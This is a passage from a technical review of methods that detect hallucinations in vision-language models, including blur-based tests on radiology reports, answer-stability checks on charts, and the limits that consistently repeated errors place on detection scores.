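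The full method asks the model 30 questions, so some of its lead could come from using more answers. A version with ten questions still reached 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER. The paper's comparison at equal compute mistakenly sets this score against the other methods' results on PhD rather than AMBER. The best of those methods reached 0.76 on AMBER, so UHP Detection still leads, but by less than the paper reports.

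A classifier trained on one benchmark may perform worse on another. One trained on Qwen2.5-VL's answers to AMBER had a ROC-AUC of 0.68 on PhD, compared with 0.79 for one trained on PhD. The method also works only for yes-or-no questions so far. Extending it to free-form answers, which Ezzati and colleagues leave to future work, would require reliable labels for whether each generated statement is a hallucination.

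### Statements that persist whether right or wrong

Radiology reports often state that something is absent, such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). If a scan shows no fluid, a model can correctly write this phrase and repeat it after someone blurs the lower part of the lungs, because the blur hasn't hidden any fluid. If there is fluid, a model that writes the phrase only because it is common in reports may also repeat it after the blur, so the phrase can be equally stable whether it is right or wrong.

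*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies clinical statements that the image doesn't support, or even contradicts. Its method, CLEAR, splits a report into short phrases and uses another model to find the part of the scan that each phrase refers to. It blurs that part, asks for a new report and checks whether the phrase still appears. It also measures how well the phrase matches the image before and after blurring, and a learned estimator combines the measurements into a risk score.

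They tested four models on two sets of reports and two sets of questions. On the MIMIC-CXR chest X-ray reports, CLEAR's ROC-AUC was between 0.68 and 0.80, which was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than VASE's. On the VQA-RAD questions, it was slightly lower than VASE's for two of the four models. The comparison somewhat favours CLEAR because, unlike SE and VASE, it has a learned estimator.

Statements of absence or normality remained difficult for CLEAR, making up 80% of its false alarms and 87% of the hallucinations it missed. This doesn't prove that they are harder than other statements, because they may also make up most of a typical report. But Zou and colleagues also found that persistence alone didn't reliably separate hallucinations from valid negative findings and standard phrases. In radiology, it would therefore be sensible to judge a distortion test separately on present and absent findings.

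Changing the blur radius from 5 to 20 moved the ROC-AUC on MIMIC-CXR by less than 0.004 for both models tested. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it may also be that much of the method's information doesn't come from the blur. Two of the estimator's inputs need no blurred image: whether a phrase claims that something is present, and how well the phrase matches the original scan.

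Stable answers can also mislead outside medicine. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) degraded pictures and asked models which objects they contained. It reports that hallucinations increased only to a limited extent until the picture was removed altogether, and that models rarely chose "unknown" when that was an option. An answer that doesn't change as the picture gets worse may therefore reflect the model's tendency to keep its answer more than the strength of the evidence.

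### Recognizing the object but not knowing the fact

Some questions require a fact that isn't in the picture. A model might correctly recognize a pale tussock moth and then say that it is native to the East Coast of North America, when it is native to Europe and Asia. If mild blur leaves the moth recognizable, the model may repeat the same wrong answer.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with four models and two sets of such questions. They first checked whether a model recognized the pictured thing by asking it to confirm the right name and reject three wrong ones. If the model recognized it but answered the question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question. The model still failed in 51% to 64% of all cases for plants and animals, and in 37% to 38% for celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. In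 another 13% to 21% of cases, it answered correctly only when the question included the name.

These shares show that a model can often detect the visual details it needs and still answer wrongly. They are high partly because Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank picture, so they don't represent ordinary image questions.

Uncertainty scores based on the model's answers were little help in these cases. Vo and colleagues tested how well such scores predicted whether a model would answer correctly after recognizing the object. The best score for each model had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.314, compared with 0.296 for random scores. The researchers didn't test distorted pictures. A model that doesn't know a fact may guess differently each time, so not all of these errors would be stable. But if its answer changes under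 mild distortion, the change probably comes from guessing at the fact rather than doubt about the picture.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found that a model's confidence score can change while its answer stays exactly the same. A distortion test that compares only the final answers can therefore miss a change in confidence, and an unchanged answer doesn't prove that its confidence score is reliable. The paper's main results don't cover scores based on repeated answers.

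### Does a partial signal still help?

One could reply that no method catches every error, and that stability is still useful if consistent errors are rare. The answer depends on how rare they are. The chart experiments give one of the few direct figures, and the published totals for Qwen2.5-VL-7B imply the following counts:

| Answers across eight restyled charts | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
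| At least six agree | 97 | 526 | 16% |
| Fewer than six agree | 176 | 101 | 64% |

Accepting only the more stable answers would keep 69% of all answers and reduce the error rate from 30% to 16%. But the stable group still included 36% of all wrong answers, and 36% of the unstable answers were right.

If ECS then removed 54% of the wrong answers in the stable group and 14% of the right ones, about 9% of the remaining answers would be wrong. Data edits can therefore remove many of the chart errors that restyling leaves behind. This estimate assumes the false-alarm rate is the same for stable right answers as for all right answers.

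The share of wrong answers that are stable can vary a lot even within one benchmark. For pie charts, all or all but one of the wrong answers were in the stable group. For two other types of chart, only 3 of about 23 wrong answers and 2 of about 35 were in that group. An average share measured on one mix of questions could therefore be badly wrong for another.

Consistent errors also limit the best possible ROC-AUC. Suppose a share $s$ of the wrong answers never change and so get the lowest possible score. At best, each of them ties with a right answer, which counts as half, while every other wrong answer ranks above every right one. This gives

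$$\text{ROC-AUC}\leq 1-\frac{s}{2}.$$

If 10% of the errors are consistent, the limit is 0.95, so a score could still be very good. With 36% the limit is 0.82, and with 80% it is 0.60. Consistent errors may be one reason for SE's near-chance results on football clips, but nobody has measured what share of the errors there are consistent.

Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied text-only models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. As the models grew, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much less common, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. Nobody has shown the same trend for distorted images, and distorting the image might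 reveal some errors that resampling misses.

On self-consistent errors, SE had a ROC-AUC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Its low scores were almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected errors for which the answers agreed. Other methods also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.53 to 0.75, and classifiers trained on the model's internal states gave 0.75 to 0.86 when tested on the same kind of question they were trained on.

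Adding the internal states of a second model raised those results to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure comes from text questions about trivia and science. On the videos that contradicted common expectations, three models often gave the same wrong answer, so a second model would have been much less useful as a check.
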